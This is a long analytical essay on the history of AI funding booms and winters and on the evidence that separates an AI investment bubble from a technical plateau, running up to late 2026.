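The losses of the 1980s were much larger. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford claimed that an expert system needed only a few hundred well-chosen rules to match a professional's decisions. The most persuasive example was XCON, which worked out the parts needed for each computer that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in *Communications of the ACM*. Few other companies could find or afford such people, and the market for the software collapsed.

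Much of the money came from large companies and venture capital, but governments also encouraged the boom. In 1983 DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced the Strategic Computing Program. It planned to spend $1 billion over ten years, and one of its goals was a self-driving army vehicle. Total federal funding for AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $252 million in 1986 and $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

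Private customers left while that total was still rising. Many had bought Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. Product sales at Symbolics, the largest maker, fell 45%, from $101.6 million in its 1986 financial year to $55.6 million in 1988. A rival, Lisp Machine Inc, went bankrupt. Texas Instruments lost money on its automation and AI businesses in 1987, according to Tech Monitor's *Texas Instruments 1987 net sales declined moderately*. Some of these sales would have disappeared even if expert systems had worked perfectly, because general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others cost less and were improving quickly.

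DARPA abandoned the army vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to high-performance computing. Its budget for basic research in information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Grosz (2005) recalls in *Whither AI* that researchers were still worrying about an AI winter in the mid-1990s. Expert systems survived on a modest scale. A 1997 review put the North American market at about $250 million and the number of separate systems in use at more than 12,000.

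### Researchers who saw it coming

In 1984, while the AI boom was still growing, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on whether it would end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, within five years, the army's vehicles fail to move, Japan gives up, every start-up fails and large companies lose interest. Researchers then rename their projects because nobody will fund anything connected with AI. He thought this unlikely but said older researchers were deeply uneasy about how much people expected.

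Roger Schank, also of Yale, explained how the money might disappear. Large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people, so they staffed the groups with programmers, many of whom had read one book on the subject. Those groups would produce less than their companies expected. Company presidents would complain to the Secretary of Defense, and research would lose its funding, even if AI could have delivered with better staff or a few more years.

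John McDermott, the designer of XCON, doubted that disappointment leads people to withdraw support. He considered several mistaken beliefs a customer might hold, such as that an expert system never makes errors or that anyone can build one after a day's training. In each case he expected the customer to become better informed and carry on. He thought that if some projects succeeded, a company whose own project had failed would believe it might be luckier next time. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among AI companies but thought the government would keep paying and probably pay more.

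Ohlander was right for four years, during which federal funding rose 2.6-fold. What followed was much closer to Drew McDermott's worst case, although some start-ups survived. Schank was right that a shortage of skilled people would cause trouble. However, Haigh attributes DARPA's retreat to disappointing projects and budget cuts, and the industry's collapse to customers who could not keep the systems running. John McDermott had overlooked the possibility that a better-informed customer may find that a product costs more to maintain than it saves.

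### Was there a first winter?

Many accounts combine the cuts of the 1960s and 1970s into a single "first AI winter". Alan Bundy, who had joined Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, gives the usual version in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), saying that Lighthill's report drastically reduced funding around the world.

Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2023) disputes that AI went through a winter in the 1970s. SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, supposedly the depths of the winter, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so SIGART's growth did not just reflect the growth of computing. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily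 more common in English-language books during the 1970s.

Haigh suggests that the story of an AI winter came from people at a few famous laboratories, who felt DARPA's new demands most and later wrote the memoirs. The National Research Council's history suggests that even those laboratories lost less funding than the story implies. DARPA asked Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford for more reports and more practical results, but its funding for them did not "even diminish much".

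Membership figures measure interest rather than funding. A researcher can join a society in the same year that he loses his grant. Some of the cuts were real. In addition to the cuts to machine translation and British AI, DARPA stopped funding speech recognition after spending $3 million a year on it for five years. One of the resulting systems may have met the programme's target, but nobody had settled in advance how to test the systems, and DARPA cancelled the planned second phase. Robotics lost funding too, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular.

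The usual story therefore holds for particular subjects and countries but not for the field as a whole, because interest in AI grew in the 1970s. Only the slump after 1987 was clearly a winter, so the forecasts of 2018 have one full precedent rather than two.

### Why the money stayed after 2018

Investment grew every year, even though people had noticed by 2018 that AI was falling short. By then Piekniewski's essay had spread widely, and carmakers were missing their dates. In December 2019 a blogger republished parts of the 1984 panel in *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019), and thought that much of it read as if it had been written that year.

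| Year | Growth in AI investment | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Over 70%, from about $5.4 billion to $9.3 billion | Venture funding of start-ups |
| 2019 | 5.7% | All private investment, worldwide |
| 2020 | 9.3% | All private investment, worldwide |
| 2021 | More than 100%, to about $93.5 billion | All private investment, worldwide |

The 2018 figure comes from the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers and the data firm CB Insights, as quoted in *AI Winter Sets In*, and the others come from Stanford's AI Index. The index revises its totals between editions, so the growth rates are more reliable than comparisons of dollar amounts across editions. Investment in 2020 was only about 16% higher than in 2018, and each year fewer new companies received money. Disappointment may have slowed the growth, but it did not cause a fall.

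One possible reason is that AI had many funders. Three agencies acting together could end most American work on machine translation, and one council could cut off most of a British department's money. In 2018 no single body had that power. A second funder helped speech recognition, because IBM continued the research after DARPA stopped. But the expert systems industry also had many funders, including DARPA, Xerox, Texas Instruments and dozens of venture investors, and this didn't save it because they all saw the same products disappoint.

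Rich parent companies also helped. DeepMind's losses, which had alarmed some observers, were less than 2% of Alphabet's $30.7 billion profit in 2018. A company that profitable can wait a long time for results, but it may choose not to. Several of the companies that dropped AI in the 1980s could easily have afforded to continue.

Useful products are a stronger explanation. Advertising and search already gave large companies a reason to keep paying for AI, whereas ALPAC had found no such use for machine translation. Expert systems were useful at DEC, but few other customers could copy that use. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which university and company laboratories also turned into products at about the same time. Databases became standard in almost every large firm and made Oracle one of the world's most successful businesses.

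Language models also improved greatly between 2018 and 2020, just as self-driving cars were disappointing their backers. Investors could therefore move their money from self-driving cars to language models without leaving AI. Sponsors of machine translation had seen no comparable advance in the twelve years after the New York demonstration.

| Case | Many funders | Rich parent companies | Products that paid for themselves | Major new results soon after |
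|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966 | No | No | No | No |
| British AI, 1973 | No | No | Few | Some |
| Expert systems, 1987 | Yes | Some | At a few companies | No |
| Deep learning, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most, especially since deep learning had all of them. But the comparison with expert systems suggests that products and new results mattered more than the number or wealth of the funders.

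The table also omits interest rates, which were very low in 2020 and 2021. Total venture funding roughly doubled in 2021, so AI funding could double too with almost no change in AI's share. When interest rates rose in 2022, private investment in AI fell by more than a quarter, even though the technology was improving rapidly. Between 2018 and 2022, the cost of capital seems to have affected AI funding more than disappointment did.

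### What a fall in investment would do to AI progress

The winter forecasts are based on the assumption that slow progress drives away money. A lack of money can also slow progress, because developers have relied on more computing power to improve their systems and need money to pay for it.

In earlier slumps, research could continue cheaply. James and Janet Baker began their work on speech recognition in DARPA's cancelled programme, continued it at IBM, and in 1997 sold a program that could take dictation at normal speaking speed. Other researchers developed neural networks through the 1990s under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that loss of faith in the dominant methods made room for new ones. A small group with an ordinary computer could do important work in those fields, but no small group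 can pay for a leading language model today.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading language models was growing four- to fivefold a year, while better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. Using the lower growth figure, the two together are equivalent to a twelvefold increase in computing power each year. By a rough calculation, if a bust stopped the growth in computing power but methods kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at 44% of its former pace (log 3 ÷ log 12), and a year's worth of improvement would take about 27 months. Researchers also need computing power to test new methods, so a bust could slow that work too. If methods improved by a factor of only 1.7 a year, the same improvement would take about four and a half years.

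Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker made a more careful estimate in 2025, using METR's time horizons. They assumed that finding better methods also requires spending on computing. Time horizons and computing power had both grown at steady rates since 2019, so they concluded that slower growth in computing power would slow the growth in horizons proportionally. Using OpenAI's own projections, in which its computing power grows more slowly in later years, they estimated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. This scenario assumes only slower growth in computing power, so a collapse in investment could cause a longer delay.

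The estimate could also be too pessimistic. It assumes that AI will not speed up its own development enough to make up for scarcer computing. A bust would also leave existing data centres in place, and their new owners might rent them out cheaply, as the buyers of bankrupt cable companies did with bandwidth. Universities and small laboratories could then afford more computing than they can now, at least until the chips became obsolete. The leading developers would probably suffer most, because they depend on each generation of data centres being much larger than the last.

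### What debt changes

In 2018 AI research relied mainly on shareholders' money and the profits of large technology companies, neither of which had to be repaid by a set date. A disappointed shareholder can sell to someone more hopeful, and the company keeps the money it has already raised. But by 2026 even some of the richest companies were spending more than their operations brought in and borrowing the difference.

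Suppose one company earns $120 billion in cash and spends $100 billion of it on data centres. After a disappointing year, its managers might cut that spending to $80 billion. Another company earns $100 billion but spends $150 billion, borrowing the other $50 billion. If lenders refuse, it must cut its spending by a third at once, even if its managers and customers are as enthusiastic as ever. If it also has to repay $20 billion of old loans that year, it must cut its spending by almost half.

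Lenders also have less reason than shareholders to be patient. A shareholder may accept a high risk of loss for a chance to triple his money, but a lender who has agreed to 9% interest earns no more than that, however well AI does. If the annual chance of default rises from 2% to 10%, and a default costs the lender half of the loan, the expected loss rises from 1% to 5% a year, more than half of the interest. A change in outlook that shareholders would ignore could therefore stop new lending.

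Debt also weakens the protection that AI gained after 2018 from having many separate funders, because developers, cloud companies and data-centre builders now depend on one another's contracts and often on the same lenders. AI products bring in far more revenue than they did in 2018, so lenders have more reason for confidence, but borrowers have less time to justify it. Alphabet could let DeepMind lose money for years while it waited for better results, whereas a company with a large loan due in 2027 has to satisfy its lenders by then.

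## What evidence would distinguish a bubble from a plateau

A lender deciding in 2027 whether to renew a data-centre company's loan has to judge whether AI systems are still improving, and whether the income from them will repay what investors have spent. Neither answer determines the other, so four cases are possible.

### Four cases

The table shows the evidence expected in each case over a year or two. Investment is recoverable if future income will repay it with a reasonable return.

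| Evidence | Sound boom (progress continues, investment recoverable) | Bubble only (progress continues, investment not recoverable) | Plateau only (progress stalled, investment recoverable) | Bubble and plateau (progress stalled, investment not recoverable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results on unseen tasks | Keep improving | Keep improving | Level off at every leading developer | Level off at every leading developer |
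| Gains per unit of computing power | Close to the past trend | Close to the past trend | Far below it, whatever the method | Far below it, whatever the method |
| Paid use and renewals | Grow, and customers renew at full price | Grow, but too slowly to fill the data centres | Grow slowly, and customers renew for present uses | Flatten, and many customers leave |
| Prices of AI services | Stay well above cost | Fall towards cost or below it | Stay modestly above cost | Fall below cost |
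| Revenue against capital expenditure | Revenue catches up | Revenue falls further behind | Companies cut spending to match revenue | Revenue stalls while old commitments fall due |
| Borrowing terms | Ordinary | Get worse even for companies with growing sales | Change little, as companies borrow less | Get much worse, and some lenders stop |

Unseen tasks are tasks that developers could not have trained on, because they were written after training or kept secret. Scores on older tests can stop rising just because few mistakes remain, as happened with ImageNet. Gains per unit of computing power also need a baseline, because modest gains from a larger model are normal under the scaling laws. In a plateau, gains from both new training methods and larger models would be much smaller than before.

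Falling prices are a bad sign only if costs fall more slowly. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a job that costs it $6, and a year later charges $2 for the same job, which now costs it 60 cents. The price has dropped by 80%, but the gross margin has risen from 40% to 70%.

Renewal rates can reveal weak demand that total sales hide. A company with 1,000 customers that keeps 60% of them and signs up 800 more will have 1,400 a year later. Its customer count will have grown by 40% even though four in ten of its original customers left. If it again keeps 60% the following year but signs up only 200 new customers, its customer count will fall by 26%.

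A company can also move from one case to another. If progress stops after investors have paid for more of it, an investment that looked sound becomes unrecoverable. Chips, however, keep their value longer when nothing better replaces them.

### How much an observation is worth

An observation helps to separate two cases only if it is much more likely in one than in the other. In odds form, the rule is

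odds of a plateau afterwards = odds before × (chance of the observation in a plateau ÷ chance of it in a bubble)

Suppose an investor has narrowed the possibilities to "bubble only" and "plateau only", and thinks them equally likely. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Observation during one year | Chance if bubble only | Chance if plateau only | Probability of a plateau afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
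| AI shares fall by 30% | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| Results on new tasks stall | 5% | 70% | 93% |
| Results on new tasks keep improving | 95% | 30% | 24% |

The fall in share prices barely changes the investor's view, because shareholders would sell in either case. Stalled results are 14 times as likely in a plateau as in a bubble, so they would leave the investor nearly certain of a plateau. Continued improvement is weaker evidence for a bubble than a stall is for a plateau, since results on some tasks might keep rising for a while after progress had mostly stopped.

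Falling shares are more useful for detecting that something is wrong. If shares had only a 20% chance of falling that far in a sound boom, a fall would be three times as likely in a bubble, and two and a half times as likely in a plateau, as in a sound boom. The investor would still not know which problem to worry about.

When several share indexes fall on the same day, the evidence for a bubble is only slightly stronger than when one falls, because the indexes contain many of the same companies. If one fall raises the probability of a bubble from 50% to 55%, five falls should leave it close to 55%. Treating the five as independent evidence would wrongly raise it to 71%.

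### How often steep rises end in crashes

The economist Eugene Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and doubts that anyone can identify one in advance. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) tested this in *Bubbles for Fama*, using American share prices from 1926 to 2014. They looked for industries whose shares returned at least 100% in two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. They also required a return of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries only recovering from a slump. They found 40 such episodes, and counted an episode as ending in a crash if the shares then fell at least 40% from a peak within two years.

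Twenty-one of the 40 industries (53%) crashed, compared with 14% for all industries in any two-year period. Crashes were more likely after steeper rises, and the pattern was similar in other countries.

| Minimum rise over two years | Share of US industries that then crashed | Share of sectors in other countries that then crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 53% | 50% |
| 150% | 80% | 67% |

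Fama was nonetheless largely right about returns. On average, the 40 American industries neither gained nor lost over the next two years. Some kept rising. Health-care shares, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for three years. The industries that did crash rose by another 30% on average beforehand, so an investor who bet against them immediately could have lost a lot of money before prices fell.

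Crashes were more likely when share prices had become more volatile, when their rise had accelerated, when companies were issuing many new shares, and when newer companies had gained more than older ones. Sales growth did not help identify which American industries would crash. This weakens the bulls' argument about AI, which relies heavily on fast revenue growth.

The 80% figure comes from only 12 crashes in 15 episodes, which would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 96% even if the episodes were independent. They were not, since four of the 40 industries belonged to the same dot-com boom. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) extended the analysis and concluded more cautiously that booms make both large losses and large gains more likely but do not reliably predict crashes. The danger seems lower still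 for whole national markets. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) found that markets that doubled in value gave back those gains only about 10% of the time. Giving back the gains is a stricter test than a 40% fall, because a market that has doubled must fall by 50% to return to where it started.

None of these studies examines why shares crashed. Coal shares met the definition in 2008, although coal had not become a worse fuel. A crash in AI shares would be consistent with a bubble, a plateau or a recession, and only other evidence could distinguish them.

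Robin Greenwood applied the warning signs to AI in a January 2026 interview for American public radio (Guo, 2026, *Are we in an AI bubble?*). He thought AI shares were expensive, but less so than internet shares at their peak. Parts of the market had become more volatile, but prices were not accelerating much, and he concluded that the market was in an "early bubble".

Two of his signs have become more worrying since then. By the middle of the year, shares in the chipmakers Micron, Intel and AMD had each risen by more than 150% in three months, according to StockCharts' *Is This an AI Bubble?*. The site chose shares that had risen steeply, so they don't represent the industry, but their rises clearly count as acceleration. JPMorgan analysts quoted by Fortune (2026) warned in June of a "rapidly increasing equity supply", and Anthropic's record share sale followed in November.

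How often people talk about a bubble is a poor guide. In *Bubble Beliefs*, Stolborg and Greenwood (2025) found that journalists rarely used the word "bubble" about individual American shares that soared and then crashed, even during the crash. The investment writer Klement, in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*, concluded that constant talk of an AI bubble made an early crash unlikely. But investors were warning loudly of a bubble in October 2026, just before Nvidia's shares lost more than 30%.

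### Conditions for a technology bubble

Studies of famous bubbles can't show what causes them, because the same conditions may have been present in many booms that ended well. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, therefore examined 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970, whether or not speculators had taken an interest in them. They identified four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

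- Uncertainty about how anyone will make money from the technology, and who will.
- Pure plays, companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology and whose shares the public can buy.
- A story that leads many investors to the same belief, often helped by a dramatic event such as Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic.
- Novice investors, who are less likely to recognise what nobody can know.

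Electric arc lighting is the best example, because the same system had different financial histories in two cities. Charles Brush amazed crowds when he lit a square in Cleveland in 1879. Rich local businessmen funded his company, and its shares hardly traded. In London, small investors could buy shares easily and had up to two weeks to pay. Electrical companies registered in Britain in the first five months of 1882 had £9 million of authorised capital, and in mid-May Brush's British affiliate lost £600,000 in value in three days. The technology worked equally well in both cities, so the difference probably came from who could buy the shares.

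Goldfarb and Kirsch then applied their conditions to 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and keyhole surgery. They say the conditions make a bubble more likely, but that none is necessary or sufficient. They also discuss technologies that they would have expected to produce bubbles but that did not.

Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if many novices were investing and a recognisable story accompanied the rise. Two of their four conditions are therefore partly built into the definition of the outcome they are meant to predict. They define a bubble this way to separate foolish bets from reasonable ones that turned out badly, but the definition excludes a boom in which professionals overpay. Much of the money for AI data centres comes from large companies, insurers and private lenders, which are hardly novices.

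The conditions still help to explain why the disappointments of 2018 did less financial damage than critics expected. Investors then had few ways to invest in AI alone, because Google and Facebook earned most of their money from advertising and most AI start-ups were private. In 2025 Goldfarb told the journalist Brian Merchant that AI scored 8 on the pair's scale of 0 to 8, the highest possible risk. A year later the public could buy shares in Anthropic, which is much closer than Google to being purely an AI company. But the score measures the risk of a bubble and would be the same whether AI was improving or had stalled.

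### Value, gauges and the hype cycle

A more direct test compares an asset's price with an estimate of what it is worth. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, propose measuring the excess as

excess = log(price) − log(estimated value)

The difficulty is estimating what a company is worth. Suppose a company trades at $300 billion. An analyst who expects slow growth might value it at $200 billion, which gives an excess of 0.41. Another who expects fast growth might value it at $400 billion, which gives −0.29. The analysts agree about the price and the accounts but disagree about whether there is a bubble. Wang and Chen acknowledge this problem and recommend looking for several kinds of evidence at once, separately for chips, data centres, AI models and applications.

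They think real revenue supports the largest suppliers of AI infrastructure. Nvidia's revenue was $81.6 billion in one quarter of 2026, of which $75.2 billion came from data centres. That is good evidence about Nvidia's present business but poor evidence about the boom as a whole, because Nvidia's sales are its customers' capital expenditure. Those sales would be just as high if the customers had bought too much and not yet realised it.

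In September 2025, Azeem Azhar, who writes the technology newsletter Exponential View, proposed five gauges for judging whether AI is a bubble. They cover investment as a share of national output, investment relative to the industry's revenue, the growth of that revenue, share prices relative to profits, and the quality of the funding. Azhar rated each green, amber or red by comparing it with earlier booms, including railways and telecoms. He concluded that the AI boom had not yet become a bubble.

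By December 2026 the gauges would be more mixed. Revenue is still growing extremely fast, but this year's planned spending by the four largest hyperscalers is more than seven times the annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July. That ratio somewhat overstates the strain, since other companies also sell AI and not all the spending is for AI. Funding quality has clearly worsened as companies have turned to debt.

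Anyone can update Azhar's five gauges, but the boundaries between colours depend on his judgement and a handful of past booms. Revenue affects more than one gauge, so a single good or bad year could change several colours at once. None of the gauges measures what AI systems can do, so a plateau would show up only after it had slowed revenue, perhaps a year or more after tests had detected it.

The best-known tool is the hype cycle, which the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. It is a curve of expectations over time that rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climbs gradually to a "plateau of productivity". This last phrase means steady, widespread use, not a plateau in technical progress. Each year Gartner's analysts place technologies along the curve.

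Few technologies follow the hype cycle. The venture investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's annual charts in 2016 and found that, of more than 200 technologies, only a handful had moved from early excitement to mainstream use in roughly the predicted way. More than 50 appeared in only one year's chart. In 2024, The Economist traced a range of technologies and estimated that perhaps a fifth went through the whole cycle. Of those that fell into the trough, about six in ten never recovered. Both reviews required judgement about what counts as the same technology and what counts as a recovery, but neither supports treating the cycle as a law.

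The hype cycle's record on AI is no better. Gartner placed deep learning at the peak in 2018, but investment kept rising and the technology soon improved greatly. It placed generative AI in the trough in 2025, the year Anthropic's revenue grew more than tenfold. Expectations may well have cooled among the managers Gartner advises, but the trough was not a sign of weak sales or stalled progress.

### The signs people used in 2018

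Piekniewski's early signs, such as tweets, conference sales and job changes, are weak evidence because they are nearly as likely when a field is thriving as when it is in trouble. In an October 2018 update, he counted it as a bad sign that George Hotz, who had once boasted that he could build a self-driving system in his garage, was stepping down as head of his company, Comma.ai. In the same update, he mentioned that Andrew Ng was building several start-ups, which would be difficult if investors were losing interest in AI. To learn anything from such moves, one would need to count all the departures and arrivals in the field and compare them with other years.

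His treatment of conference tickets shows a different mistake. He dismissed the quick sell-out as hype lagging behind reality. If poor sales would have supported his forecast, though, good sales must count against it at least a little. Suppose he thought a winter 40% likely, would have raised that to 60% if tickets had sold slowly, and gave slow sales a 25% chance. The two possible results must average out to his starting point:

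40% = (25% × 60%) + (75% × x)

This gives x = 33%, so a quick sell-out should have lowered his estimate from 40% to 33%. Poor sales should have changed his mind only if good sales would have changed it too.

The most useful evidence in the update came from people who were spending the money. Klaus Fröhlich, BMW's head of research and development, said everyone in the industry was growing nervous about wasting billions of dollars on self-driving cars. A company director has good reason not to say this in public, so his remark was informative about investment in self-driving cars, though it had little bearing on AI in general.

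Optimists also relied on weak evidence, and in Issues in Science and Technology, Funk criticised them for citing growth in patents, scientific papers and venture funding as proof of innovation. Scientists had doubled their output of papers in ten years, even as several studies found that research was becoming less productive. He suggested asking how many customers were using a technology, what they thought of it, whether its suppliers made money, and whether cost and performance were still improving. These questions closely match the middle rows of the four-case table, and a company can answer most of them from its own records.

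### Forecasts that cannot fail

The claim that hype lags behind reality makes a predicted collapse harder to test, especially if the forecaster gives no date. The forecaster can then count a fall in funding as confirmation and explain a rise by saying that hype has yet to catch up with reality. Piekniewski gave no date and expected the bubble to take "a while" to deflate.

Zitron's *AI Bubble 2027* has a date in its title, but he begins the essay reluctant to give "any direct timelines" for the collapse. Some caution is reasonable, because people can have good grounds for thinking that shares are too expensive without knowing when others will agree. Robert Shiller drew attention to high share prices in December 1996, and they then doubled. But if a warning has no date, investors can't tell whether the forecaster was early or wrong.

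Greenwood and colleagues set a two-year limit for this reason. Under their rules, someone who called internet shares a bubble in 1996 could not claim to have been right when the shares crashed in 2000. The limit is arbitrary, and it counts some slow declines as non-crashes, but it lets other people check whether a prediction came true.

A forecaster who can't name a year can still state a probability for each year. Suppose one person thinks AI funding has a 20% chance of collapsing in any year, another thinks the chance is 3%, and an onlooker thinks they are equally likely to be right. The chance of eight years without a collapse is 0.8⁸, or 17%, on the first view and 0.97⁸, or 78%, on the second. One year without a collapse wouldn't refute the first view, but after eight, roughly the time since Piekniewski's essay, the onlooker should give it a probability of only 18%.

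The claim that hype lags behind reality can be tested once someone specifies how long the lag can last. If progress had stopped by mid-2018 and funding follows progress within three years, funding should have fallen by mid-2021. Instead, private investment more than doubled in 2021.

A fair forecast of an AI winter would name a measure, a size and a deadline. An earliest date alone, as in Rodney Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions, isn't enough. One such forecast would be that Stanford's AI Index will report at least 50% less private investment in AI for 2028 than for 2026. A matching forecast of a plateau might be that no system released by the end of 2027 will do substantially better than the best system of December 2026 on tasks written after its training, with the tasks and the margin fixed beforehand. It helps to keep bubbles and plateaus separate because one of these forecasts could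 prove right and the other wrong.

### The internet in 2000, AI in 2018 and AI now

The next table applies the same evidence to three moments, including the peak of the internet boom in 2000. The internet had no benchmarks like those for AI, so the first row needs a substitute measure for that year.

| Evidence | Internet, early 2000 | AI, mid-2018 | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on unseen tasks | No equivalent, but traffic was doubling yearly | Mixed, with image classifiers doing worse on new pictures | Improving fast, especially in mathematics and programming |
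| Gains per unit of computing power | No equivalent | Disputed | Unknown for the leading models |
| Paid use and renewals | Many users, but too few paying customers | Spreading, with no figures on renewals | Growing very fast, with few figures on renewals |
| Prices | Often below cost | No good figures | Above the direct cost of service at Anthropic |
| Revenue against capital expenditure | Far behind | Large companies could pay from profits | Growing fast but far behind |
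| Borrowing terms | Easy, then suddenly tight | Hardly relevant | Easy for the strongest companies, very hard for some others |
| Closest case | Bubble only | Sound boom, except in self-driving cars | Sound boom or bubble only |

Early 2000 is the clearest of the three. Goldfarb and Kirsch describe eToys, an online toy shop that investors valued at $7.7 billion in February of that year, over 250 times its 1999 revenue of $30 million. Toys "R" Us had as much revenue in a single day and made a profit, but investors valued it at less. The Nasdaq index, which had risen fivefold since August 1995, lost 77% between March 2000 and September 2002. Meanwhile the internet kept improving and people used it more, so an investor who checked only whether the technology worked would have missed the problem.

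Other evidence was available before the crash. Venture investors with less than five years' experience made 40% of venture investments in 2000, up from 10% in the early 1990s. The managers of eToys openly said they were losing money on purpose to build the brand. But Amazon also sold goods at a loss, and its long-term shareholders did very well, so these signs were more useful for identifying a dangerous market than for picking the companies that would fail.

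The verdict on 2018 relies partly on hindsight. At the time, an observer could reasonably have thought a plateau possible, because new tests of image classifiers had given worrying results and the advances in language were only starting. The case for a bubble across all of AI was much weaker. The companies spending the most on AI were very profitable and had little need to borrow, and self-driving cars were the only large area where investors were paying mainly for future income.

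As of December 2026, the evidence against a plateau is strong. Systems have solved previously unsolved mathematical problems, which are about as unfamiliar as tasks can be, and scores have risen on tests of finished office and freelance work. Progress has not stalled so far, though it could in 2027.

Whether investors will recover their money is much less certain. Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological revolutions, describes an early phase in which investors build too fast and revenue comes too slowly. In March 2026 Thompson argued that AI might be a rare exception, because revenue was surging alongside spending. He was right about the growth, but the dollar gap between spending and revenue can widen even when both grow at the same rate. If spending rises from $400 billion to $800 billion and revenue from $50 billion to $100 billion, both double, but the gap grows from $350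 billion to $700 billion.

The answer may also differ between companies. A hyperscaler with a profitable advertising business can survive years of poor returns on its data centres, while a company that rents out chips and pays 16% to borrow cannot. Wang and Chen concluded in May 2026 that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. Their conclusion fits the evidence but is hard to disprove unless one names those parts.

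### What is still missing

The most useful missing figure is how much existing customers keep spending. If companies that began paying for AI in 2025 spent more in 2026 without large discounts, demand is probably lasting. If they spent less, growth depends on finding new customers, as in the invented company above. A rough substitute is how often pilots lead to adoption. Understanding AI reports that in the MIT study behind the 95% figure, companies adopted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT after 40% of pilots, compared with 5% for custom-built tools. Adopting a tool is a better sign of lasting demand than testing it, but it doesn't show whether the customer will still be paying two years later.

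Outsiders also don't know how much AI revenue comes from customers whose money doesn't originate with AI suppliers or investors. A furniture company that pays for a chatbot out of its profits is stronger evidence of demand than a start-up that pays with last year's venture funding. There is no good public record of what four- or five-year-old AI chips earn, either. If their rental prices hold up, the optimistic assumptions about chip lifetimes are right, and lenders can worry less about the value of their collateral.

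Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used to train their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether a better score came from a better method or from much higher spending. Independent testers could help by giving successive models the same new tasks with the same spending limit, then reporting the success rate and the cost. A steady rise in success at a fixed cost would be strong evidence that progress is continuing in a form customers can afford.

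Some financial figures may soon be easier to obtain. As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish regular accounts, so investors will be able to follow its revenue, costs and commitments every quarter. It does not have to publish renewal rates, although many software companies do when the rates are good.
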